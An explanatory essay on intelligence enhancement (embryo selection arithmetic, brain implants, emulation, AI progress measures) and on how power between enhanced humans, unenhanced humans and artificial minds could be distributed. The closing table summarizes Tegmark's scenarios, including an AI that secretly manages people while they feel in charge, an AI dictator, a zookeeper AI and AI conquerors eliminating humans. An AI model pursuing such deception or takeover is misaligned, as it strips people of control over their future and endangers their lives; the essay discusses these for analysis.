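# Human roles and power after intelligence enhancement: the possible outcomes and which would be acceptable

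## Intelligence enhancement, power and status

Intelligence enhancement is any technology that produces intelligence well above today's human range, in people or in machines. The term covers the genetic selection of embryos, implants that connect brains to computers, software copies of brains, and artificial intelligence (AI). Greater intelligence could speed up science and medicine. It could also leave ordinary people living beside minds far more capable than their own, and they might lose their influence, their rights or their lives.

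Human intelligence amplification is the part of intelligence enhancement that makes people themselves more intelligent, by genetic, neural or other means. It produces enhanced humans, people whose cognitive ability has been raised by technology and who are still recognisably human. Unenhanced humans have today's range of abilities. A posthuman is a being that is descended from or made out of humans and has central capacities far exceeding those of any present human. An artificial mind is a mind that runs on computers, whether or not it is conscious. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes a similar definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which also leaves open what the mind runs on and whether it has experiences.

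Public debate often fails to distinguish enhanced humans from intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) blamed much of the confusion on the use of the word "singularity" for two different prospects. One is superintelligent machines, which writers usually present as a threat. The other is superintelligent human descendants who have merged with their technology, which writers usually present as a triumph. Whether enhanced humans would be safer than superintelligent machines is a separate dispute.

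### The routes

Embryo selection works through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score. The method is comparatively safe because it doesn't alter any DNA and the parents choose among children they could have had anyway, but this also limits what it can achieve.

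Editing, unlike selection, alters the DNA. Gwern points out in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that each edit adds little, the tools can damage cells, and a score that predicts a trait can't be used to tell which variants cause it. Iterated embryo selection would be a more powerful form of selection. A laboratory would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, pick the best embryos, turn those back into stem cells and repeat the process for perhaps a dozen generations. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey from October 2024, identifies the main bottleneck for such methods as the epigenome, the chemical state of the DNA that an embryo needs for healthy development. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid that problem, but the survey gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit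 on the gain, because an adult brain has already done most of its developing and many cells would never receive the edits.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, and some experimental versions also write signals back. Headsets read through the skull, while implanted electrodes give a sharper signal but carry a risk of bleeding, infection and scarring. Erler and Müller describe people with paralysis who steer wheelchairs or operate tablets by thought, and a headband being tried in some Chinese schools that is supposed to track pupils' attention. The entrepreneur Elon Musk hopes that such devices will eventually yield superhuman intelligence, though it is much less clear how they would do so. According to the 2024 survey, implants then offered fewer than ten thousand connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and the electrodes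 killed more neurons than they recorded. A more fundamental problem is that no one knows how to write a program whose output a brain could use for thinking. The survey therefore rates connecting distant brain regions, or two brains, to each other as more promising.

Brain emulation would copy a mind onto a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how its neurons behave and run the model. The copy might think faster than the original, use more hardware than would fit in a skull, and exist in many instances. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, scientists partly understand the processes inside a neuron that take less than a second, but know very little about those that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. A nearly successful emulation might have distorted values, or give AI developers a major advance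 without preserving anyone's mind. An emulation counts here as an artificial mind because it runs on a computer, even if it has a person's memories.

AI used as a tool does not change the user's brain. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which supplies the answer to a long multiplication without making anyone better at arithmetic. They distinguish enhancement proper, which changes how a person functions, from intellectual augmentation, which also includes tools that only improve the result. Their other examples include software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis and a proposed moral adviser that would work out what a user's stated values imply. Tools can still raise what a group of people achieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 examining the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno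 a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff told METR that they worked mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous AI work was still the smaller part. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

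Autonomous AI pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Whether a system is autonomous or a tool depends on its use as much as its design, since the same model can answer a question or run a project. Machines surpassed all humans in some narrow fields long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaZero later surpassed people at Go, chess and shogi. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good raised a larger possibility, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines that can design better machines do so repeatedly. The AI route does not require enhancing people or waiting for children to grow up.

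### How much embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is the one human route whose yield anyone can estimate with a pocket calculator. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Suppose a polygenic score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ among unrelated people. Its predictions for those people then have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Brothers and sisters vary less, because the genetic variance within a family is half of that in the population, so for the embryos of one couple the figure is

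15 × √(R²/2).

If the predicted scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of two embryos will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above a randomly chosen one, the highest of five 1.16, the highest of ten 1.54 and the highest of a hundred 2.51.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings and a perfect additive predictor, which captures without error every genetic effect that simply adds to the others. In the formula this is R² = 0.5, since such effects account for half the variance in IQ. The gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is then 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. For a predictor that explains a fifth of the variance, the spread among siblings is 15 × √0.1, or 4.7 points, and the gain is about 7.

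Academic polygenic scores have so far explained less than a fifth of the variance in cognitive ability. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* reports about 12% by early adulthood, based on a study that followed more than 10,000 people from around the age of two. How far the figure can rise is disputed. Gwern's analysis combines estimates from unrelated people and finds that common genetic variants could explain at least 33%. A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a large study of siblings to estimate a ceiling of 14%, at a time when the public score explained 4.9%. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the gain from embryo selection grows only with the square root of the share of variance explained (R²).

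| Share of variance explained | Standard deviation among siblings (IQ points) | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect additive predictor) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 33% (Gwern's estimate for common variants) | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 14% (the sceptical ceiling) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 12% (recent academic scores) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 4.9% (earlier public score) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

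All of these numbers are on the high side. They hold only if the couple has that many healthy embryos, the top-scoring one survives storage and implants, the parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers, and the score works as well within a family as the halving rule implies. The last condition is doubtful for this trait in particular. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that cognitive and educational traits show the most evidence of family-level effects, such as parents passing on both genes and a home environment. Those effects help a score predict differences between families but not between siblings. Losses in the clinic reduce the gain even more. The median IVF patient has about five embryos, and when Gwern modelled two real patient populations with the best score of 2016, an ideal gain of about 3 points shrank to 0.39 points in one and 0.68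 in the other.

Embryo selection yields limited gains even with many embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and only 11.5 from two hundred, so it considers other techniques.

A gain of 7 points would put an average child ahead of about 68% of the population. That is perhaps worth having, but it is well inside the human range. According to the sceptical essay, one person's score typically changes by 8 points when the test is repeated a month later. If every family gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, however, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple. Even so, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* forecasts in its abstract significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger ones possible if selection continues over generations.

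To get beyond the human range, a programme would need something like iterated selection. The 2024 survey estimates that raising the score itself by ten standard deviations, at an accuracy of about one third, would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The survey's target is seven standard deviations, a level expected in one person in a trillion. These estimates assume that the relationship between score and IQ stays linear far beyond the range of any population in which researchers have checked it.

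### How soon

A child conceived at the end of 2026 would finish school and university and begin research about 20 to 25 years later, between about 2047 and 2052. The procedure for iterated selection does not exist, so that wait has not begun. Implants and gene editing in adults, if they worked, would avoid the wait for a child to grow up.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that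 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

There are good reasons not to extrapolate that trend. Gains have been steepest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and developers train models on exactly these tasks. In the same update, the models did poorly on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than any benchmark and that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter. He adds that the length of these tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between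 June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

Suppose the pace immediately falls to a tenth, or one doubling every three years. Twenty to twenty-five years would allow about seven or eight doublings, enough to extend a working week to between two and six working years. Progress in judgement could be slower still. But AI progress would have to almost stop, through technical failure or political decision, for a generation of enhanced researchers to reach adulthood in a world that AI had not already changed. Proposals to amplify human intelligence as an answer to AI therefore depend heavily on delay. The survey acknowledges this and bets that there is probably time.

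### Power, political standing and moral status

Power is the ability to determine what happens, including against the wishes of others. It is distinct from intelligence, since a dull heir to a throne may have much more power than a brilliant prisoner. Intelligence helps a mind gain power by inventing, planning or persuading, if that mind has some freedom and the means to act. Power also does not require an office. If everybody follows an AI system's advice on money, medicine and votes, then whoever shapes the advice has power, and perhaps the system does too. Erler and Müller raise a small version of this worry, that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests.

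Political standing consists of the legal and civic rights a being holds, such as the rights to vote, own property and make its own decisions. Governments can grant some of these rights without the others. For example, a foreign resident may be allowed to own a house but not to vote. A company can own property and sue people, even though it has no feelings.

Moral status concerns how much a being's interests count morally and what others may not do to it. The law can get this wrong, as it did with enslaved people, who had the same moral status as their owners but almost no political standing. A newborn also has moral status, though it cannot vote or sign a contract. Philosophers disagree about what confers moral status, and candidates include sentience, reason and membership of the human species. They also disagree about whether a vastly superior mind would have more of it than a person.

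The three can therefore belong to different parties. An artificial mind might run an economy without legally owning anything or being able to suffer, while humans keep every right they have today but decide very little.

### Six things humans could keep or lose

A person who fears that humans will "lose out" to superior minds could have any of six losses in mind. The first is existence, which includes both the survival of people now alive and the continuation of human generations after them. The second is welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, in health, comfort and freedom from suffering. The third is income and property, which give people resources they can spend, save or refuse to sell without asking permission. A patient in an excellent hospital may have welfare without income or property.

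The fourth is political standing. The fifth is control over the collective future, meaning power over the largest decisions, such as which new minds to create, what to do with the Earth and whether to settle space. Hardly any individual has ever had much of this control, though humans together have had nearly all of it. The last is esteem or purpose, which is the respect of others and the sense that one's own efforts make a difference.

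Familiar cases, and one imaginary one, show that these come apart.

| | Existence | Welfare | Income and property | Political standing | Control over the collective future | Esteem or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pampered pet | Yes | High | None | None | None | Affection |
| Poor citizen of a democracy | Yes | Often low | Little | Full | A small share | Varies |
| Rich foreign resident | Yes | High | Ample | Partial: no vote | Only what money buys | Varies |
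| Idle heir who feels useless | Yes | Mixed | Ample | Full | A small share | Little |
| Comfortable last generation | For themselves, with no successors | High | Ample | Full | Ends with them | Varies |

When people imagine life under kind superiors, they think most readily of the pet. Its row is good in two columns, existence and welfare, and empty in three. The poor citizen's row is also good for existence, but is nearly the reverse of the pet's in the other columns. Which of the two is better off depends on how much each good is worth, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about a scenario.

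A scenario here is a combination of the six. If each were simply present or absent, there would be 33 combinations. Humans exist in 32 of them, which differ in the other five, and humans don't exist in the last. Real outcomes come in degrees and may differ from person to person. For example, humans might keep control over the collective future, but with a few hundred people holding all of it.

It also matters how secure each good is. A pet's comfort lasts only as long as its owner's interest, and the pet can't make the owner continue to provide it. A citizen's pension is more secure because it is required by law and voters can remove a government that stops paying. If voters lost that power, the pension might continue unchanged for decades, but its recipients would depend on the government's goodwill, as a pet depends on its owner's.

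## Outcomes when only some humans are enhanced

Enhancement will not reach everyone at once. If artificial minds stay less capable than people, or governments restrict them, power among humans will depend partly on who gets enhanced, how early and by how much.

Three broad outcomes are possible. The first is wide enhancement, in which most families use the technology to some degree and ability varies continuously between people with no enhancement and people with a great deal. The second is a hereditary enhanced class, a minority that keeps the technology to itself, marries within itself and passes on its advantage along with most of the wealth. The third is separation into species, in which the enhanced and the unenhanced can no longer have children together.

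Unenhanced humans survive in all three outcomes, at least at first, and may live comfortably. They mainly risk losing control over the collective future, and then whatever depends on that control. Family ties would give them some protection. The first genetically enhanced children will have unenhanced parents, and under wide enhancement most enhanced people will have less enhanced relatives. A closed class loses those ties after a few generations, and a separate species can't regain them by marriage.

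### The GenRich and the Naturals

The molecular biologist Lee Silver wrote the classic account of the hereditary class and the separate species in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997). The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such technologies, abridges the main passage in *Advocates of Species-Altering Technologies*. In Silver's scenario, set a few hundred years from now, one American in ten belongs to the "GenRich", who carry synthetic genes and control the economy, the media, entertainment and the knowledge industry. The rest are "Naturals", who work as labourers or in low-paid services. Eventually the two groups can't interbreed, and they feel about as much romantic interest in each other as a person today feels for a chimpanzee.

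Silver did not tell this story to argue for a ban. He thought a society that values individual freedom above all else would struggle to justify any restriction, and that the global market would prevail anyway.

The scenario requires that, for many generations, the price keep most families out and the GenRich marry almost only each other. Silver soon doubted both conditions. In *Liberation Biology*, a Reason interview from about 1999, he said he had backtracked in the paperback edition. He argued that enhanced genes would spread through the whole species because no human population is sexually isolated, as the spread of AIDS had shown. He also no longer believed that only a tenth of the population would have access, though he wouldn't guess whether the figure would be 50% or 80%. He expected opinion to change as it had with IVF, which nearly everyone said they would refuse until they saw other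 people's babies.

By 2000 he had moved the dividing line to the one between rich and poor nations. In another passage that CGS quotes, he wrote that if the cost of the technology fell as it had for computers, most of the Western middle class could afford it, while the gap between rich and poor nations might widen with each generation until they had no common heritage left. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, since genes cross borders as well as class lines. Both can be true only if rich countries add new advantages faster than marriage and migration spread the old ones.

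Two other quotations on the same page concern the stability of a GenRich class. The economist Lester Thurow asked what parents would do if they could add 30 points to a child's IQ, and warned that a child whose parents declined would be the stupidest in the neighbourhood. Under that pressure, families who could pay would adopt the technology quickly, and those who couldn't would be hurt. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the best engineered chromosome would be twenty or thirty years out of date by the time its owner had children, so the children would need the new version. A family that lost its money could therefore lose its lead over other enhanced families, and the class would depend on inherited wealth at least as much as on inherited genes.

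### Hibbard's feedback argument

Bill Hibbard, who writes on the ethics of AI, offers a different reason to expect a permanent elite. He argues that wealth and intelligence will reinforce each other. *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* gives the shortest version of his argument.

1. People today have roughly equal intelligence. An English speaker can learn French, and nearly everyone masters the same daily skills.
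2. Technology will turn intelligence into something money can buy, whether as a larger brain or as a machine that serves its owner.
3. More intelligent people will earn more money.
4. They will spend some of it on more intelligence, so their lead will grow.
5. The most intelligent will eventually speak languages that the less intelligent can never learn.
6. Important decisions will take place in those languages, and everyone else will lose their part in them.

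To support the second step, Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares minds to trucks, ships and computers. The largest of these are orders of magnitude bigger than the average ones, and he expects minds to vary as much once people manufacture them. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) proposes the number of people a mind can know well as a practical measure of its intelligence. A human can know about 200. A mind that knew billions of people individually could predict and influence politics and markets in detail, and two such minds could discuss the results in terms no one else would understand. Hibbard expects them to leave ordinary people out of decisions about politics and markets, as adults leave out children.

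Hibbard adds that some people are already nearly a million times richer than the average. At present everybody dies, and societies rely on inheritance taxes to stop family fortunes from growing without limit. If the richest people could live indefinitely and buy intelligence in proportion to their wealth, he thinks they would come to own and rule the world.

In the book, he considers a comfortable outcome the most likely. The most intelligent people would be compassionate and meet everyone's physical needs, while most people would devote themselves to family, friends, sport and art and watch scientific progress as spectators. He calls this "bread and circuses". But he also allows that the most intelligent might let the others perish, or that society might try to equalise everyone's intelligence.

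The third step of Hibbard's argument is weaker than he suggests. His examples of people who rose from relatively humble origins by the quality of their minds include Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, but Gates's father was a prominent lawyer and Buffett's was a congressman. Intelligence does help people earn money, but the loop accelerates only if they earn enough to buy an even larger lead in intelligence.

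The fifth step is weaker still, at least for enhanced humans. Hibbard argues that average minds won't have enough neurons to learn the new languages, but selecting embryos doesn't give anyone a brain many times larger than usual. Mathematicians already talk in ways that most people can't follow, and the rest of society copes by asking them what their results imply. This requires trust and gets riskier as fewer outsiders can check the answers, but it doesn't shut everyone else out of politics. The exclusion Hibbard describes becomes more plausible when some people have attached large amounts of computing power to their brains or own machines that think for them.

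### How a gap would grow

Whether a lead becomes permanent depends on how the others catch up. Suppose enhancement first gives some families a 10-point IQ lead, and they pass every gain on to their children. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Generation | Gap if others get each gain one generation late | Gap if others never get any gain | Gap if each lead buys half as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
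| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50.6 |

If everyone else gets each gain one generation after the leaders, both groups keep improving and the leaders stay 10 points ahead, however far the technology goes. This is still unfair to each generation of latecomers, but the gap doesn't keep growing.

Hibbard's loop corresponds to the last column, in which the gap is multiplied by 1.5 each generation. If each gap is r times the one before, the gap in generation n is 10 × rⁿ⁻¹. The gap grows without limit if r is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if r is below 1. For example, if r is one half, the gap falls from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then about 1.3.

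The middle column shows the case without feedback, in which the enhanced gain 10 points per generation and the others gain nothing. For the first four generations, the gap is at least as large as in Hibbard's loop, which overtakes it only in the fifth. Over those four generations, or about a century, exclusion alone could do as much damage as compounding wealth. A society worried about a caste should therefore look first at access, which it can observe and change long before anyone knows whether r is above 1.

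For embryo selection, the feedback loop is also limited because gains grow slowly with the number of embryos. A couple who wanted a gain 50% larger than the best of ten embryos provides would need nearly sixty embryos, and increasing that gain by another 50% would take more than two thousand. By contrast, a person with twice the money can buy about twice as many machines. So the feedback argument applies best to people who buy computing power and worst to people who buy better embryos, though many readers will picture a genetic elite.

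### Whether ability would form a continuum

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, doubts that a caste would form. He gives his reasons in the online discussion of Hänni's essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. He considers only genetic enhancement, which he expects to be the main route.

He argues that uptake would be slow and would happen in small steps that everyone could see. Science isn't very secretive, and people notice when many clinics offer a new service or a company attracts huge investment. That would give society time to spot a growing inequality, regulate the technology and widen access. By the time the strongest methods reach their first users, many more families will have adopted the previous ones. Parents also want different things, so some would only reduce the risk of disease, some would raise IQ slightly,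 and some would raise it as far as they could. Finally, he expects early users to reach a limit on what genetics can do, perhaps one that lasts decades, which would give others time to catch up.

He also argues that parents have only partial control over the result. He estimates that usable genetic effects account for roughly 20% of the variation in IQ. The rest comes from genetic effects that nobody can yet use, chance in the womb, culture and people's own choices. Parents can shift a child's likely ability but can't set it precisely. Benson-Tilsen expects all this to produce a broad continuum, though he concedes that the point about control may need numbers to support it.

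The numbers partly support him. If usable effects explain 20% of the variance in IQ and parents somehow set all of them to the same value in every enhanced child, the other 80% of the variance would remain. The children's IQs would then have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.8, or 13.4 points, so enhanced people would still differ from one another almost as much as people do now.

Enhanced people could still differ from everyone else if their average IQ were high enough. Suppose that IQ follows a bell curve in both groups, with the usual standard deviation of 15, and that the enhanced average is d standard deviations higher. The chance that a random unenhanced person outscores a random enhanced one is Φ(−d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table also shows who would have the highest scores if a tenth of the population were enhanced, which is Silver's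 figure for the GenRich.

| Gap between averages | Chance that the unenhanced person scores higher | Enhanced share of everyone above IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 32% | 45% |
| 15 points (one standard deviation) | 24% | 65% |
| 30 points (two) | 8% | 93% |
| 45 points (three) | 2% | 98% |

If the gap were one standard deviation, an unenhanced person would outscore an enhanced one about one time in four. Colleagues and neighbours couldn't reliably tell who was enhanced. "Continuum" is a fair description of that society. Yet the enhanced tenth of the population would supply about two thirds of all people with IQs above 145. If the most powerful jobs went to the highest scorers, the GenRich could dominate them even though the two groups overlapped heavily in ordinary life.

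Two groups whose averages are three standard deviations apart barely overlap, so "continuum" no longer describes them. Selecting once among ten embryos would produce a much smaller gap, but iterated embryo selection, at an estimated 50 points, might produce a larger one. Benson-Tilsen's reply therefore depends on many families using intermediate amounts. If families were spread evenly between no enhancement and 50 points, someone from the lower of two groups 5 points apart would outscore someone from the higher group 41% of the time, and there would be no natural place to draw a line. But people at the bottom of the whole range would still outscore those at the top only about 1% of the time. A continuum makes it harder to define a caste and easier to marry across the range, but it doesn't limit how unequal the two ends can be.

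### Separation into species

A separate species is much harder to produce than a closed class. The two populations would have to stop interbreeding almost completely for a very long time, because even a little mixing would keep them from diverging into separate species. The genetic changes would also be small compared with ordinary human variation. A programme might change hundreds or perhaps thousands of variants, whereas two unrelated people already differ at millions. Benson-Tilsen thinks speciation is a worry for hundreds of years from now, if it happens at all.

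Mixed marriages would erode the lead as well as the barrier. If one parent has a purely genetic advantage of 10 points and the other has none, their child inherits 5 on average. After two more such marriages, the advantage falls to about 1 point. The family loses most of its lead, but the variants spread to many more families. Silver relied on this process when he gave up his original prediction.

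There are two ways around this. Engineers might one day write whole genomes from scratch or add an artificial chromosome carrying dozens of genes, which Silver, in an interview with Reason, described as a project for the next two or three decades. Changes that large could interfere with reproduction between people who had them and people who didn't, especially if someone designed them to. The other way is cultural, since some communities would reject the technology on principle, even if it were free, and marry among themselves while the rest of the world changed.

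Benson-Tilsen replies that this would be their choice, and that most people grow more comfortable with a technology once it proves safe, as he thinks many Christians have with IVF. The reply works better for the parents than for their children, who would grow up with the consequences of a choice they didn't make. Enhanced and unenhanced people could also stop marrying each other long before biology prevented them from having children together, and that social barrier would be enough to create a hereditary class.

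### Majorities and dangerous minorities

Unequal ability matters most if it lets a few people do what everyone else wants to prevent. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a defence of human intelligence amplification, Benson-Tilsen argues that wide access to amplification would help prevent this. His main example is the development of dangerous AI, which he says most people don't want but some pursue anyway. Human societies usually rely on a strong moral majority to restrain the few in such cases.

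A technology that empowers only a small group can defeat society's ability to prevent misuse in two ways. People who already intend harm may capture it and escape regulation, or the people who have it may start to misbehave because nobody can stop them. If everyone has the technology, the majority also becomes better at noticing problems, arguing, investigating and writing rules. Benson-Tilsen calls this "empowerment that democratizes" and says it depends on wide access.

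He also argues that greater intelligence favours the majority, because doing great good usually takes more understanding than doing great harm. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Greater intelligence should therefore help most with the problems people haven't been able to solve, including how to govern dangerous technology.

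Wide access to enhancement works well where the majority can use its numbers. If a thousand able people look for fraud and ten commit it, making all of them cleverer probably leaves the investigators ahead. It works less well where one successful attack is enough. If everybody gained 7 IQ points, the number of people above 145 would quadruple. The majority would have four times as many defenders at that level but might face four times as many attackers, any one of whom could do irreversible damage. It would then gain only if its defences improved faster than the attacks, which differs between technologies. In the years before access is wide, the first users would have the advantage.

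### Genomic liberty and its critics

*The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen's main proposal for law, holds that parents have the right to choose their children's genomes freely. He compares this right to freedom of speech, which protects statements that many people dislike but still has exceptions. States could restrict choices that are clearly very unsafe, that remove a core part of human nature such as empathy, that cause extreme harm to other citizens, or that leave a child permanently unable to communicate its state of mind. They could also forbid parents from using another person's DNA without consent, and forbid genetic choices by parents who are severely incapable of judging them.

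Within the general right, Benson-Tilsen singles out some choices for stronger protection. Parents could always refuse to intervene. They could pass on their own traits, so deaf parents could choose to have a deaf child. They could also move a child closer to the median on any trait, which he calls "typicalization". Suppose a couple's children would have an expected IQ of 85, and the couple want to raise it to 95. He argues that stopping them would protect the privilege of people who are already cleverer, because the change reduces inequality.

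He is right about that couple, but the principle also protects other couples. Parents who expect a child with an IQ of 130 could aim for 145 under a separate protection for choices meant to benefit the child. If both couples act, the gap between their children grows from 45 points to 50. The effect on inequality depends on which families use the technology most, and under genomic liberty each family decides how much to use it.

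The most direct criticism is that the principle makes unequal access legitimate. As a negative right, it stops the state from interfering but doesn't entitle anyone to help. Benson-Tilsen also supports wide access, but treats it as a separate positive right. Critics reply that the technology would still reach some people long before others, and that the delay could damage society even if everyone eventually got it. A lead of one generation would cover the whole education and early career of the children who missed out.

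One version of this objection concerns countries more than classes. Rich governments could afford to subsidise the technology for their citizens and would have strong reasons to, while poor countries would fall behind. Resentment might then make it harder for states to cooperate when they most needed to, for example on AI. Nuclear energy shows that a useful technology can fail to spread everywhere. Governments might also withhold the best methods, as they have restricted exports of advanced computer chips. Benson-Tilsen answers that genetics would be harder to hoard. Much of the research appears in public journals and takes place in several countries, whereas a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. That is a good reason to expect the knowledge to spread, but poor countries would still need clinics, trained staff and money to use it.

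Other critics object to giving parents so much discretion. Some would replace genomic liberty with a rule against harm. Parents could decline to edit, but could not make changes that children would on average be unhappy about, such as lowering IQ from 130 to 80 or causing blindness. Others would wait for methods that change the genes of a living person who has asked for it. Such methods would settle the question of consent and let adults catch up without waiting a generation, but waiting for them would postpone any benefit until someone solved a much harder technical problem.

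### Subsidy, public provision and prohibition

Clinics in 2026 offer embryo selection but none of the methods that might create a large gap between enhanced and unenhanced people, so any price for those methods is a guess. Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong genetic enhancement could cost between $5,000 and $25,000 per embryo. He puts IVF at about $8,000 to $20,000 and attributes that price mainly to rules about who may perform the procedure, expensive branded drugs and overheads.

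He prefers subsidies. Governments would fund open research, prevent monopolies and give parents a general voucher, so that officials couldn't reward particular genetic choices. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so vouchers at the prices he gives would cost $18 billion to $90 billion annually if every family used one, which a rich country could pay. Results would still be unequal, because wealthy parents can add their own money and some families will refuse on religious grounds. Vouchers also wouldn't help people in countries that can't fund them.

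The state could go further by running the clinics itself and giving every family the same treatment. This could close the gap in quality that private spending creates. The main danger is that the state would gain influence over which children people have. Hibbard's 2008 paper notes that the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised people they classed as mentally retarded in the first half of the twentieth century. Benson-Tilsen opposes nationalising the industry, and doubts that governments and charities could build enough clinics by themselves. Another participant in the same discussion half-seriously proposed a lottery for a limited supply, but noted that people would not sign up evenly.

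Prohibition aims to prevent inequality between enhanced and unenhanced people by stopping enhancement itself. In *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, Darnovsky and Hosman (2017) warn that altering the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm could cause irreversible harm to health, begin a new era of eugenics and create new kinds of inequality and discrimination. They reported that more than 40 countries formally prohibited it, but that 2017 count doesn't show what the law is in 2026. It also covers only changes to DNA. A country that bans these could still allow selection among unaltered embryos, which could produce the same inequality more slowly.

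The people it is most important to stop could also evade a ban most easily. Wealthy parents could travel to a country that allowed the procedure, and their children would return with an advantage that few others could get. If the ban held, everyone would lose the possible benefits, including lower risks of disease. Hibbard considers a permanent ban politically impossible because people want health, long life and better minds too much.

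Hibbard proposes regulation as a middle course between subsidies and bans. Anyone given significantly more than normal human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other minds, with extra weight for those who are unhappy. This addresses the power of enhanced people directly, whereas subsidies and bans only change who is enhanced. It is also the least feasible remedy for a government to carry out, because it assumes that engineers will be able to design the motives of an enhanced brain, which nobody can do now. A law could demand a promise of benevolence, but unenhanced people would have no reliable way to check it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard himself is cautious about relying on enhanced people to be kind, and cites experiments in which people with more power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more.

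## Outcomes when artificial minds are the most capable

Most artificial minds would lack the family ties that connect enhanced humans to unenhanced ones. They could also run faster than people and exist in many copies, so they might come to do most of the world's thinking. The position of humans would then depend on who commands these minds or, if nobody does, on whether the minds have a reason to leave humans anything.

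### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, briefly defines them. The table sorts them by who makes the largest decisions. Cyborgs are people with machine parts, and uploads are emulated brains.

| Who decides | Scenario | What happens | What humans keep |
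|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth it produces | Existence and control over the future; the rest depends on which humans are in charge |
| Humans | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research | Existence; only the rulers keep control |
| Humans | Reversion | Society gives up advanced technology, in the style of the Amish | Existence, standing and purpose, with less comfort |
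| Humans, within limits | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as possible | Most things, but technology stops advancing |
| One superintelligence | Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while they still feel in charge | Existence, welfare and a feeling of control |
| One superintelligence | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Existence and welfare |
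| One superintelligence | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Existence, for some |
| Many kinds of mind | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights | Existence, property and some standing |
| Many kinds of mind | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | Existence, income and standing |
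| Artificial minds | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children | Pride, until the last human dies |
| Artificial minds | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Nothing |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humans die out by other means before anyone builds a superintelligence | Nothing |

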